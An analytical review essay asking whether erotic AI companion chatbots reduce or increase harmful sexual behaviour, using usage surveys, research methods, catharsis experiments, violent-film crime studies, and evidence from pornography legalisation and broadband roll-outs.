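# Erotic AI companions: substitute or escalation? What research on pornography and sex work predicts

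## Erotic AI companions and the two predictions about them

An erotic AI companion is a chatbot that plays a persona and has sexual or romantic conversations with its user. The persona usually has a name, a personality and some memory of earlier chats, and many products add a voice or generated pictures. Some people expect these products to replace more harmful behaviour, while others expect them to lead users towards it. Research on erotic chatbots themselves is recent, so most of the evidence for either view comes from research on pornography, prostitution, strip clubs and sex dolls.

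Erotic AI companions run on the same large language models as general assistants, but their developers have a different aim. Pearson and Curtis (2025), in *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences*, describe how OpenAI trained and filtered ChatGPT to be useful and harmless, so that it met most ordinary requests without producing explicit material. The maker of an erotic companion wants the model to stay in character, flirt and go along with a sexual scene. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, define romantic AI companions as systems designed to simulate romantic, sexual or emotional relationships. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, prefer a wider definition that includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition fits actual behaviour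 better, because when Willoughby and colleagues asked young adults which platforms they used for AI romance, the most common answer was ChatGPT.

Dedicated companion apps such as Replika give the user a single partner to name and shape. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but the figure doesn't separate out users who are still active or who talk about sex. Character platforms such as Character.ai offer many personas, and people move between them. General chatbots enter the market when their makers relax the rules. xAI added a sexually explicit role-play character to its Grok app, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would relax its rules for verified adults. Some people run a model on their own computer instead. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships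 with AI, includes "locally hosted model" as an answer in its questionnaire, alongside commercial products.

### How many adults use AI for romance or sex

Estimates run from about 2 percent of adults to nearly 30 percent. Wording and sampling explain most of the spread.

The most useful American count comes from Rainie and Husser (2026), *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey that Elon University ran with the polling firm YouGov in May 2026. They screened 4,031 adults who use the internet and gave the full questionnaire to 1,000 "AI companion users", who made up 27 percent of the total. That group is much broader than its name suggests, because the seven uses that qualified a person included amusing oneself, according to the illustrated report on the survey, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Within the group, 9 percent had used AI for romantic chat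 in the past six months, and 9 percent said they use it for sexual chat or roleplay. Each figure is equivalent to about 2.4 percent of online adults. The romantic figure is a fair population estimate because romantic chat was one of the seven qualifying uses. The sexual figure may miss a few people who reported none of the seven uses.

A far higher figure, which circulates more widely, comes from a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 American adults by Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll of Brigham Young University. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, they report that 19 percent had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. Two other surveys, the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), covered companionship but not romance. The commercial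 pollster Talker Research (2026) asked about flirting and arousal.

| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered (exact words in quotation marks) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser | US online adults, May 2026 | "Romantic chat", past six months | about 2.4% |
| Rainie and Husser | the same | "Do you ever use AI for" … "Sexual chat or roleplay" | about 2.4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots "For companionship" | 4% |
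| Talker Research | 2,000 US adults, July 2026 | A flirty or romantic conversation with an AI chatbot | 11% |
| Talker Research | the same | A conversation with AI that turned the respondent on | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | nearly 3,000 US adults, 2025 | Ever chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner | 19% |
| Institute for Family Studies | the same | Interacts with AI romantic companions for sexual purposes | 7% |
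| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 partnered Americans aged 18 to 30 | Ever chatted with an AI companion that behaves "like a committed romantic partner" | 15% "often" |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Ever interacted with a chatbot in the form of an AI companion | 20.2% |

The 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole. Willoughby and Carroll added 1,000 young adults to their sample, and young adults use these products most (31 percent of young men and 23 percent of young women, against 15 and 10 percent of older men and women). Those four figures average to 19 percent only if nearly half of the respondents were young adults, who make up roughly a fifth of American adults. Reweighting the published figures to that share, with equal numbers of men and women, gives about 15 or 16 percent for ever having tried a simulated partner and about 5 percent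 for sexual use. It is also unclear what the sexual item measured. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the journal version of the survey, gives the same 7 percent as the share who had masturbated during such chats, which is narrower than "sexual purposes".

The British figure probably overstates companion use similarly. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 92.7 percent of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58 percent of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite. Their companion users were often just curious. Of these users, 31.1 percent had tried a companion only once or twice, and 7.6 percent used one daily, or about 1.5 percent of the whole sample.

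The word "relationship" also makes survey results hard to interpret. In a poll by a firm called Vantage Point, nearly 30 percent of adults claimed a romantic relationship with an AI. Gizmodo compared this with a survey by Match.com and the Kinsey Institute, in which 16 percent had *interacted* with AI as a romantic companion. Interactions should be more common than relationships, so the higher number is hard to believe. People also describe the same habit differently depending on the question. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a separate paper that shares its title with the Elon survey, 11.8 percent of chatbot users chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 51.0 percent used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot freely.

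Perhaps one in six American adults has tried a simulated romantic partner, and perhaps 2 to 5 percent use AI for sexual conversation. Men report more of this use than women, and younger adults report far more than older ones. With so few users, even a large effect on their offending would be hard to detect in national statistics. If 3 percent of adults used erotic companions, and the companions halved these users' offending from the average rate, total offences would fall by 1.5 percent, which is well within the normal year-to-year variation in crime figures.

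### What the two predictions say

Substitution means that using one sexual outlet reduces another behaviour. For erotic companions, the prediction is that people with access to one will engage less in a specified behaviour than they would have without it. Escalation means that use increases later harmful behaviour, or leads the user to more extreme material or heavier use.

Both predictions depend on what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. Knox and colleagues define harm through this kind of comparison, and they also compare the actual companion with one the company had designed more responsibly. This second comparison matters for anyone setting product rules, because a companion might leave its users better off than they would be without it and still do avoidable damage.

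The argument for substitution is that a person with an urge that would otherwise lead to a victim, a purchase or a risk satisfies it with software, and nobody else is involved. Kuznetsova, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues the opposite. An AI girlfriend can never refuse, so a user can rehearse ignoring refusal, and violence that is acceptable in a virtual space "can normalize similar behavior toward real people." Kuznetsova also states as known fact that internet pornography increased sexual violence, but cites no study for this contested empirical claim.

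Much of the public argument goes wrong by leaving out the object of the verb. Replace what? Escalate to what? At least five things could go down or up:

- sexual violence, which is what most people are worried about, and which is both rare and hard to measure;
- paid sex;
- human-made pornography;
- sex with a partner;
- the user's own consumption, in hours or in how extreme the material is.

A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others. If chatbot users cut their pornography viewing by half, that would be substitution, but we could infer almost nothing about assault from it, because most people who watch pornography never assault anyone. The effects can also go in different directions within one person. Someone might watch less pornography, have less sex with a partner and spend more hours each week on increasingly strange role-play, all at the same time. Substitution is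 not always welcome. Fewer assaults would be a clear benefit, but many people would see it as a loss if a chatbot displaced a willing human partner.

The two predictions can both be true. A companion could calm most of its users and make a few of them more dangerous. The overall effect would then depend on the size of each group and how much its behaviour changed.

### How researchers test such claims

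The cheapest design is the correlational survey, in which researchers ask many people at one time about their use and about some outcome, then check whether the two are correlated. In the 2025 survey by Willoughby and Carroll, more than half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes were at risk of depression, almost double the rate among other men, and *Counterfeit Connections* calls the link strong. But according to Dolan's account of the journal article, users scored only slightly higher on depression after controls for age, gender, social media use and religious attendance. Part of the raw gap may therefore come from other differences between users and non-users.

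The remaining correlation has two rival explanations, which recur throughout research on sexual media. A selection effect occurs when people already inclined to something choose the material. For example, a depressed man may download a companion app because he is depressed. A socialisation effect occurs when the material changes the user, as when a man grows used to a partner who always agrees and becomes impatient with people who don't. Both effects produce the same correlation, and statistical controls can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

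A longitudinal study follows the same people over months or years. If heavy use in January predicts aggression in December among people who were equally aggressive in January, selection becomes a weaker explanation. It is still possible, since something else, such as a divorce or a drinking problem, may have increased both use and aggression.

Laboratory experiments deal with selection directly by randomly assigning volunteers to one kind of material or another, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. But the experiments are less realistic. Exposure lasts minutes, and the volunteers are often students. Ethics boards would not let researchers measure actual assault, so experimenters use a stand-in, such as an attitude scale or the loudness of a noise blast that a volunteer chooses for a stranger. The main dispute is therefore whether the stand-in tracks real violence.

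To study real crimes, economists mostly use natural experiments, such as changes in law or technology. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare the change over time in places that had a reform with the change in places that did not. Suppose recorded assaults fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 people in a region that legalises something, and from 80 to 76 in a region that changes nothing. The estimated effect is a fall of 6 per 100,000, the difference between the first region's fall of 10 and the second's fall of 4. This estimate is valid only if, without the reform, assaults would have fallen by the same amount in both regions. Researchers check whether the two regions' rates moved together before the reform. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven.

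Synthetic control is a variant for cases where only one place reforms and no other place closely resembles it. Researchers compare that place with a weighted average of several unreformed places, choosing the weights so that the average tracks the reformed place in the years before the reform. The gap between the two after the reform is the estimated effect. As a check, researchers repeat the analysis as if each unreformed place had reformed, and see how often a gap of similar size appears by chance.

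An instrumental variable is an outside factor that shifts exposure but should affect the outcome in no other way. The date fast internet reached a town is a natural candidate for studying pornography. Suppose its arrival raises the share of men who watch pornography by 10 percentage points, and sexual offences fall by 2 per 100,000. Dividing 2 by 0.10 implies that offences would fall by 20 per 100,000 if a whole population of non-viewers became viewers. But fast internet also brings dating sites, games and evenings at home, and the estimate would include any effect these have on offending, multiplied by ten.

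None of these methods corrects for bad outcome data. Recorded crime can change because more or fewer victims go to the police, even when the number of offences stays the same. This is called a reporting effect. If 1,000 rapes occur each year and the share that victims report rises from 10 to 15 percent after the police open a specialist unit, the official figure rises from 100 to 150 even though the number of rapes hasn't changed. The problem is worst when the reform under study also changes victims' willingness to report, because a comparison region then can't correct for it. Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims don't depend on police records, but they need very large samples to measure a rare crime.

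A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies of one question, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces chance error but doesn't correct a flaw that the studies share. If fifty correlational surveys have the same selection problem, their average will be very precise but still biased by that problem. Journals also tend to favour striking results, so the average can be too large unless the analyst finds the unpublished studies or corrects for their absence.

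## How a new sexual outlet could lower or raise harm

A new sexual outlet can reduce harm by keeping people at home, by satisfying desire for a few hours, or by being easier to get than the harmful act. None of these effects depends on the popular argument for substitution, which is that sexual urges build up and need release, so a man who releases them on software is less dangerous to people. That argument is a version of catharsis, an old theory that did badly in experiments on aggression. An outlet can also increase harm, mostly through learning, which is slower and harder to measure.

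### The catharsis theory

Aristotle used "catharsis", the Greek word for cleansing, to describe what tragedy does to an audience's emotions. In the 1890s Sigmund Freud and Josef Breuer turned the idea into a treatment for hysteria, in which patients expressed buried emotions to relieve their symptoms. Psychologists later applied the same reasoning to aggression. If they were right, watching or acting out violence would make a person less violent. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) describes catharsis as a leading theory among psychologists until 1960.

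Laboratory experiments then suggested the opposite. Researchers typically showed one group 5 to 15 minutes of violent film and another group something harmless. Within an hour they gave both groups a chance to be aggressive, for instance by hitting a doll or giving a stranger electric shocks. In four of the first five experiments that Dahl and DellaVigna summarise in an appendix, the violent film doubled the incidence of aggression. But most of the experimenters also frustrated their volunteers, and in one case the film affected only people who had just sat through two minutes of loud noise. The effect may also be brief. In a Belgian juvenile detention centre, five days of violent films made the residents more aggressive in the evenings, but the difference had gone by noon the next day.

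Venting anger without a film does no better. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) combines 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities such as deep breathing and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Activities that raise physiological arousal, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

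Many people still feel that venting works. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, offer an explanation. They asked regular players to fill in short questionnaires before and after each gaming session for two weeks. Players were in a better mood after playing, and the more their mood improved, the more they believed that violent games drain aggression. This held even after they controlled for how aggressive the players felt. In both of their studies, players felt no less aggressive after violent games than after other games. Users of erotic companions could make the same mistake, so a user's report that the chats "take the edge off" is weak evidence about behaviour.

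These experiments concern anger and aggression, and sexual desire may work differently. But substitution is about behaviour, so it can happen even if the urge doesn't shrink. For example, an angry man who stays home on Saturday night won't start a fight in a bar, even if he remains just as angry.

### Routes to less harm

The best evidence for the first route, time spent at home or somewhere else safe, comes from a study of violent films. Dahl and DellaVigna compared American cinema audiences with police records of assaults on 1,563 weekend days from 1995 to 2004. They estimated each day's audience from box-office takings and used ratings from a parents' website to sort films into strongly violent, mildly violent and nonviolent. The records covered about 2.3 million assaults, including threats, and gave the hour of each.

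Large film audiences and low crime can share a cause, such as rain, which sends people to the cinema and keeps them off the streets. The study therefore controlled for weather, holidays, the day of the year and large television audiences. It also used an instrumental variable, predicting each film's audience from its audience the following weekend, which reflects the film's popularity but not the earlier weekend's weather.

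For every million people who watched a strongly violent film, assaults fell by 1.3 percent between 6 p.m. and midnight and by 1.9 percent between midnight and 6 a.m. The figures for mildly violent films were 1.1 and 2.1 percent. Nonviolent films had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

Assaults fall during the evening because people rarely assault anyone while sitting in a cinema, an effect Dahl and DellaVigna call "voluntary incapacitation". The size of the effect depends on how many of the viewers are violent people. One million viewers were about one in 300 Americans, and a trip to the cinema takes up about half the evening. If violent people were no more likely than anyone else to see these films, each million viewers would therefore have cut evening assaults by only 0.17 percent. The actual fall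 implies that violent people were more than seven times as common in the audience for strongly violent films as in the population. That ratio is high, but household spending diaries show that young single men went to such films at nearly three times the average rate, and the more violent of those men could have been even more likely to go.

The most likely reason assaults still fell after midnight, when the films had ended, is that people who had spent the evening at the cinema were more sober. The effect was about 1.5 times larger for assaults that involved alcohol or drugs. It was also two to three times larger among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could drink legally, than among those aged 17 to 20. Direct data on drinking were consistent with this explanation but too noisy to confirm it.

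These findings don't support catharsis. If watching violence drained aggression, the most violent films should have reduced night-time assaults the most, especially as they drew the most violent audience. Based on audience alone, Dahl and DellaVigna predicted that assaults would fall by 3.1 percent per million viewers, but they observed a fall of only 1.9 percent. The gap suggests that strongly violent content made viewers somewhat more aggressive, as it does in laboratory experiments, although the evidence is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The films still reduced assaults because the evenings they replaced were more dangerous. Laboratory experiments can't detect this benefit because they compare a violent film with a harmless one, not with a night of drinking.

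An erotic companion could have a similar effect if it keeps people who might commit assaults at home on nights when they would otherwise go out. The study found a similar pattern for home rentals, which are relevant because most people use chatbots at home. A million rentals of mildly violent films reduced evening assaults by 1.5 percent. Assaults fell by similar amounts at home and away from home, and by more when victims knew their attacker, which suggests that staying in did not simply move violence indoors. The evidence on sexual violence is weaker, because sex offences were too infrequent to give a significant result on their own. A companion is also available at any hour, so it may replace television or sleep more often than it replaces a night out.

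Assaults didn't rebound on the following Monday and Tuesday, or in the next three weeks, which suggests that the films prevented violence rather than postponing it. But the study compared weekends with each other, so it couldn't detect a slow increase in men's aggression from years of violent films, which would raise assaults on quiet and busy weekends alike.

In *Effects of violent media content*, Lindo, Swensen and Waddell (2022) studied the longer-term effects of exposure to a television show about the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts promotion. Crime, particularly assault, fell from the month of the premiere and stayed lower for many years. This is evidence against large delayed harm from violent entertainment. It doesn't rule out harmful learning, because fans presumably kept watching, and the time they spent watching could have prevented more crime than the learning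 caused.

The second route is short-term satiation. Sexual desire usually drops for a while after orgasm, so if some offences happen because a man is aroused when a potential victim is within reach, an outlet could prevent them. The evidence for this is indirect. Landwehr, Landwehr and Schmidt (2026), in *A Dress Is (Still) Not a Yes*, review experiments in which sexual arousal made men say they were more likely to behave coercively. In their earlier experiment, arousal made men rely more on a woman's clothing, and less on her facial expression, when judging whether she was flirting.

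The same experiments also show how an outlet could backfire. A companion arouses its user before it satisfies him, and a long chat may never satisfy him. The benefit lasts hours at most, so an offender with frequent opportunities might only delay offending. Satiation can't do much to prevent offences driven mainly by hostility or a wish for control. In Neil Malamuth's confluence model, for example, hostility towards women is one of the main causes of sexual aggression.

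The third route is an alternative that is cheaper, easier, less embarrassing or less likely to lead to arrest, and a companion has most of these advantages. A man who pays for sex mainly because he wants attention might find a subscription good enough. But making one product cheaper or easier to get reduces demand for another only if people see the two as substitutes. If the products are complements, like printers and ink, demand for both rises.

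*Prevalence of Masturbation and Associated Factors Among Older Adults* outlines a similar debate among sex researchers about masturbation. In the compensatory model, people masturbate to make up for missing or unsatisfying partnered sex, while in the complementary model, masturbation and partnered sex encourage each other. *A Seemingly Paradoxical Relationship Between Masturbation Frequency and Sexual Satisfaction* supports the compensatory model for men and the complementary one for women. Among sexually satisfied men, those who had more partnered sex were more likely to masturbate rarely or never. The review *Relationship between Solitary Masturbation and Sexual Satisfaction* reports that earlier research tends to show the same pattern, though not every study finds a difference between the sexes.

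The result for men weakly supports substitution, but it is a correlation and concerns consensual sex. It could also arise because partnered sex reduces the need for solo sex, rather than the reverse.

Even similar products can be poor substitutes. Dahl and DellaVigna found that when a million more people went to mildly violent films, only about 200,000 fewer went to strongly violent ones. A chat with a compliant persona is much less like a coercive act than one action film is like another, so it may be an even weaker substitute.

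### Routes to more harm

Learned scripts and attitudes are the route with the most developed theory. A sexual script is a person's mental outline of how an encounter goes, including who makes the first move and what a refusal means. Krahé, Tomaszewska and Schuster (2021), in *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression*, use a three-step account of how pornography could change behaviour. The viewer first acquires a script from the material. A real encounter then activates the script, and the viewer interprets the situation through it. If the script seems to fit, the viewer applies it.

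The content of the material strongly affects whether it lowers or raises harm. Krahé and colleagues cite an analysis of 50 top-selling and top-renting pornographic videos from 2004 and 2005, in which 88 percent of scenes showed physical aggression. Nearly all the targets responded with pleasure or neutrally. A viewer who took this as realistic would learn that aggression is welcome. Kuznetsova makes a similar argument against AI girlfriends who can never refuse.

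To test the theory, Krahé and colleagues surveyed 1,181 German university students. They multiplied how often each student watched pornography by how realistic the student thought it was. Students with higher scores had riskier scripts, involving alcohol, casual partners and unclear communication, and were more accepting of coercion. Through these scripts and attitudes, the score was linked to both committing sexual aggression and being a victim of it. But because the students were surveyed only once, this may be a selection effect, with students who already accepted coercion finding pornography more believable. The combined score also makes it hard to tell whether frequency or realism matters more. This distinction is important for chatbots because a user may chat for hours every day and never mistake the persona for a real person.

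Sexual conditioning is a simpler kind of learning, in which a neutral cue that repeatedly comes before a sexual reward may become arousing by itself. On this theory, a man who regularly combined sexual pleasure with stories about coercion might come to find coercion more arousing.

Animals clearly learn in this way. In an experiment described in *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference*, male quail lingered near a window where they had seen a female only if they had previously mated with her. The evidence in people is weaker. *Extinction and Renewal of Conditioned Sexual Responses* reports an experiment that paired neutral cues with sexual stimulation, in which men's conditioned response was less robust than women's. The review *Female Genital Arousal* concludes that conditioning studies have not produced robust effects so far, but that this doesn't rule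 out learning. Laboratory sessions are short, though, and someone might use a companion for years. Even then, conditioning would harm other people only if it changed what men do as well as what arouses them.

Tolerance means that the same material has less effect after repeated use, so the user wants more of it or something stronger. This is the usual explanation for content progression, the claim that users move from ordinary to extreme material. Researchers have tested that claim separately. Tolerance alone would lead to heavier use or stranger stories. It would lead a user to harm someone only if it also made fiction insufficient and a real act appealing. Some users would presumably get bored and stop.

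The last route is less practice with real partners. People learn to notice hesitation and accept rejection partly by dealing with others who have wishes of their own, and a companion that is always interested offers little such practice. The worry has some basis, because Landwehr and colleagues describe a poor ability to read sexual interest and disinterest as a significant risk factor for sexual offending. They didn't test whether chatbots or other solo outlets weaken that ability.

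An evening at home with an AI companion removes an opportunity to hurt somebody, but also an opportunity to learn how to treat people. The first effect is immediate, while the second might take years to appear. A shy user could also gain confidence from rehearsing conversations, so it is uncertain whether companions would improve or weaken social skills.

### Adding up the groups

If a companion calms most of its users but makes a few more dangerous, the total effect also depends on how many people in each group adopt it:

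change in harm = sum over groups of (group size × uptake × change in the rate of harm among adopters)

Uptake is the share of the group that starts using the product. The last term is the net effect of all the routes combined. Dahl and DellaVigna use a model with a similar structure. For each group, they take the effect of a film, subtract the effect of whatever the group would have done instead, and weight the result by the group's share of the audience.

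In an invented population of 1,000,000 men, 20,000 are high-risk and commit offences at a rate of 5 percent a year, or 1,000 offences. The other 980,000 offend at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, or 980 offences. In this example, an erotic companion reduces offending by 10 percent among ordinary men who adopt it and raises it by 10 percent among high-risk men who do.

| Uptake among ordinary men | Uptake among high-risk men | Change among ordinary men | Change among high-risk men | Total change |
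|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −98 | +100 | +2 |
| 20% | 60% | about −20 | +60 | about +40 |
| 60% | 20% | about −59 | +20 | about −39 |

If everyone adopts the companion, the total rises by 2 offences on a base of 1,980. A researcher using national crime figures would not notice the change and might conclude that the product is harmless, even though it prevented 98 offences and caused 100. The men who benefited and the victims of the additional offences are different people, so a flat total does not help those victims.

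In the other two rows, the companion has the same effect on each adopter, and only uptake differs. With these numbers, offences rise whenever high-risk men are appreciably more likely than ordinary men to adopt it. The film study suggests such differences can be large, since violent men were far more likely to watch violent films.

Surveys of users could mislead even more than crime figures. In the second row, 94 percent of the 208,000 users belong to the group whose offending fell. A survey of typical users would therefore show mostly reduced offending, even though total offences rose.

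The evidence on films shows some sign of hidden differences. The seminar abstract *Advertising, Movies and Crime* reports that violent films increased violent crime in some local markets, reduced it in others and made no significant difference in the rest. An abstract is weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the mix of people and alternatives varies from place to place.

The formula also needs a time period, because a companion might reduce a man's offending in the first month by keeping him indoors and increase it in the third year by changing his expectations of women. Recorded crime can also change for reasons other than the propensity to offend. The Norwegian study *Broadband Internet* separates any direct effect on that propensity from changes in reporting and from the internet's role in bringing offenders and victims together.

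Researchers don't yet know what share of high-risk men use erotic companions. Surveys show that young men are the heaviest users, and young men also commit a disproportionate share of assaults. But Dahl and DellaVigna call age and gender "relatively poor correlates of criminal behavior", and most young men in any survey will never assault anyone. To estimate the total effect, researchers would have to ask users about past aggression and attitudes to coercion, then compare their answers with those of similar men who don't use erotic companions.

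## Pornography availability and rates of sexual crime

Pornography has twice become much easier to get within a few years, first when governments relaxed obscenity laws and again when the internet reached people's homes. Crime figures from these periods show the combined effect on all groups. Reported rape did not rise sharply after legalisation in Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, Japan or the Czech Republic. Studies of the internet's arrival have better comparison groups, but their results conflict. Sexual offences rose with internet use in Norway, while studies of Germany and the United States found signs of substitution.

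### Legalisation in five countries

Most of the legalisation evidence comes from two researchers and their colleagues. *The Politics of Pornography Research*, by the Danish researcher Berl Kutchinsky, summarises many years of police figures from Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Milton Diamond of the University of Hawaii then applied the same method elsewhere, and his review *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* gives more of the European numbers. *Pornography, Rape, and Sex Crimes in Japan* (Diamond and Uchiyama, 1999) covers 1972 to 1995. A paper by Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, to which they later published an erratum, covers the Czech Republic from the 1970s to 2007.

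| Country | What changed | Reported rape | Other reported sexual offences | Non-sexual crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Sweden | Legalised in 1969 and 1970 | Modest rise | Minor offences, such as indecent exposure, fell | Violence rose far more than rape |
| West Germany | Legalised in 1973 | No rise | All sex crimes down 11%, 1972–80 | All crime up 50%, 1972–80 |
| Japan | Enforcement relaxed, fastest around 1990 | Down 68%, 1972–95 | Sexual assault up 16%, public indecency down about a third | Murder down about 40%, assault about 60% |
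| Czech Republic | Ban collapsed in late 1989 | Brief rise, then back to 500–750 a year | Child sexual abuse lower, but with peaks in 1995 and 1998 | Robbery, assault and non-sexual murder rose |

The European figures fit substitution best, because sexual offences fell or stayed fairly level while other crime rose. In West Germany, reported sexual offences against children under 14 fell by about 10 percent between 1972 and 1980, and those against children under six fell by more than half. Group rape fell by 59 percent between 1971 and 1987. A general decline in crime can't explain these falls if other crime was rising, but the sources conflict on whether it was. *Real-life World Effects of Pornography* states in one passage that non-sexual violence also fell in all three countries, while Kutchinsky, who did the original analysis, reports that it rose much more than rape.

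In the United States, reported rape increased as pornography spread in the 1970s and early 1980s. Kutchinsky noted that a change in how the authorities recorded rape could explain the increase.

Japan kept its obscenity law, but police and judges gradually stopped applying it to nudity and then to more explicit material. Arrests and convictions for distributing obscene material fell from 3,298 in 1972 to 702 in 1995. Over the same years, recorded rapes fell by about 68 percent, from 4,677 to 1,500, and non-sexual assault fell by about 60 percent. Violence in Japan was falling in general, and pornography is unlikely to explain most of that decline.

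The timing also fits poorly with substitution. Rape fell steadily from the 1970s, when the rules on pornography were still strict, but pornography spread fastest in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Sexual assault, which the Japanese police count separately from rape, stayed below 3,000 cases a year from 1975 to 1990, then reached 3,644 in 1995, just after the years when pornography spread fastest.

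The best Japanese evidence for an effect specific to sexual crime is the change in offenders' ages. The number of juvenile rapists fell by 85 percent, from 1,803 to 264, and murder and assault showed no comparable shift away from young offenders. But the figures may be unreliable, because the review gives the juvenile share of offenders in 1995 as 18 percent in one passage and 9.6 percent in another, while its own counts imply 23 percent.

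The Czech change was the most abrupt. The communist authorities punished the sale of nude pictures, but by 1995 a single publisher was selling more than four million copies of pornographic magazines. Reported child sexual abuse fell sharply as soon as the ban collapsed, then rose for several years before falling again. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss credit pornography with the falls, but attribute a brief rise in rape to the disorder of the revolution and the later peaks in child sexual abuse to a campaign against child prostitution. These explanations may be right, but if the revolution could raise the figures, it could also have caused some of the falls. Reports of child sexual abuse had also been falling since the early 1970s, long before anyone could buy pornography legally.

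### Why national trends are weak evidence

None of these studies has a control group, so we don't know what would have happened in Czechoslovakia after 1989 if democracy had arrived but the ban on pornography had stayed. The revolution also changed the police, the economy and the divorce rate within a few years, and any of these changes could have affected sexual crime or the reporting of it.

Kutchinsky and Diamond both use non-sexual crime in place of a control group, but different crimes have different causes. Robbery might rise after a planned economy collapses because people are poorer or because there is more to steal, and neither change would affect rape much. So a rise in robbery without a rise in rape doesn't show that something held rape down.

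The choice of countries is another weakness. In *Pornography, Serious Rape, and Statistics*, a reply to Kutchinsky, Childress objects that the countries were not a random sample, because Kutchinsky picked them for the wide availability of pornography there. Childress also opposed censorship and called the studies "deservedly famous". The countries that legalised pornography early may also have differed from others in relevant ways, such as the status of women or trust in the police.

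Legal definitions also change. Until 2000, Czech law counted only forced vaginal intercourse as rape. A reform then added other forced acts and male victims. This should have raised the official count, so a flat count after 2000 could hide a real fall in rapes.

The most serious problem is how rapes are reported and recorded, particularly in Japan. Johnson (2024) estimates in *Is rape a crime in Japan?* that only 5 to 10 percent of victims report a rape to the police, and that the police record half or fewer of the reported cases. If the same shares applied in 1995, the 1,500 rapes recorded that year represented at least 30,000 actual rapes. Small changes in how often victims reported rapes or police recorded them could then produce large changes in the official figures.

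Diamond argues that Japanese victims became more willing to report because the police set up specialist units in 1983 and a rape crisis centre later opened in Tokyo. If so, the true fall was larger than the recorded one. But two trends suggest that the police may have recorded fewer of the difficult cases. The share of recorded rapes by strangers rose from 61.6 percent in 1979 to 79.5 percent in 1995, and the conviction rate rose from 85 percent to more than 95 percent. The review attributes the first trend to a real decrease in rape by acquaintances and relatives. The same pattern would appear if officers increasingly turned away women who knew their attacker, because those cases are harder to prove.

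Changes in attitudes can affect the number of reported sexual crimes even when the law stays the same. *The Effects of Social Movements*, a study of #MeToo, found that the movement had a larger effect on this number than any the study estimated for fictional movements at earlier dates. Legalising pornography usually comes with wider changes in how people talk about sex, so its effect on crime is especially hard to separate from changes in reporting.

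The legalisation studies still count against the claim that pornography greatly increases rape in the general population. If it did, we would expect a large rise in at least some of these five countries, unless something else cancelled it each time. Esses (1985), in *Field Data on Availability of Pornography and Incidence of Sex Crime*, finds no obvious rapid increase in sexual offences in the Danish evidence, but considers the relationship unsettled. *Controversy Over Pornography and Sex Crimes*, a review of criminological studies, concludes that availability seems unrelated to reported rape, with some evidence of a decline in child molestation. These findings don't establish substitution, because a flat trend is equally consistent with pornography having no effect.

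### Norway: more internet, more reported rape

The internet gave researchers a better comparison, because it reached some places years before others. In Norway, a public programme with limited funding rolled out broadband access points between 2000 and 2008. *Broadband Internet*, by Bhuller, Havnes, Leuven and Mogstad, uses this roll-out as an instrumental variable.

The study uses only the part of internet use that came from the roll-out. According to *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017), a later study of Germany, this part comes from municipalities where people went online because coverage had grown in the previous year. The method works only if the order of the roll-out was unrelated to trends in sexual crime.

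In Norway, internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. Good Authority, a political science blog, quotes estimates from an early version of the Norwegian study. For each percentage-point rise in internet use, reported rape rose by 0.14 per 100,000 people and child sexual abuse by 0.16. The early version describes the rape estimate as precise and statistically significant, but not the child sexual abuse estimate. This is probably why Nolte reports no effect on child sexual abuse in Norway.

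The blog post multiplies these numbers by 50, roughly the percentage-point rise in Norwegian internet use. That gives 7 additional rapes per 100,000 people, when the total rate was about 15. By this estimate, the internet caused about half of all reported rapes and about a third of child sexual abuse. Such large effects are possible but surprising, and according to the post, a simple plot of the raw data is needed to show which places produced the result. The multiplication also assumes that the last people to go online affect crime as much as the first, which nobody has shown.

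Bhuller and colleagues set out three ways in which the internet could raise reported sex crime.

In the reporting channel, victims find support or information online and become more likely to go to the police. The study looked at individual reporting behaviour, police investigations, charges and convictions, and found no sign that reporting drove the increase. Convictions also rose, which makes it unlikely that the internet merely encouraged people to report weak cases, since reports would then have gone up while convictions stayed about the same. But convictions alone can't rule out that more victims of real and provable rapes came forward who would once have kept quiet, so the direct data on reporting matter more for that possibility.

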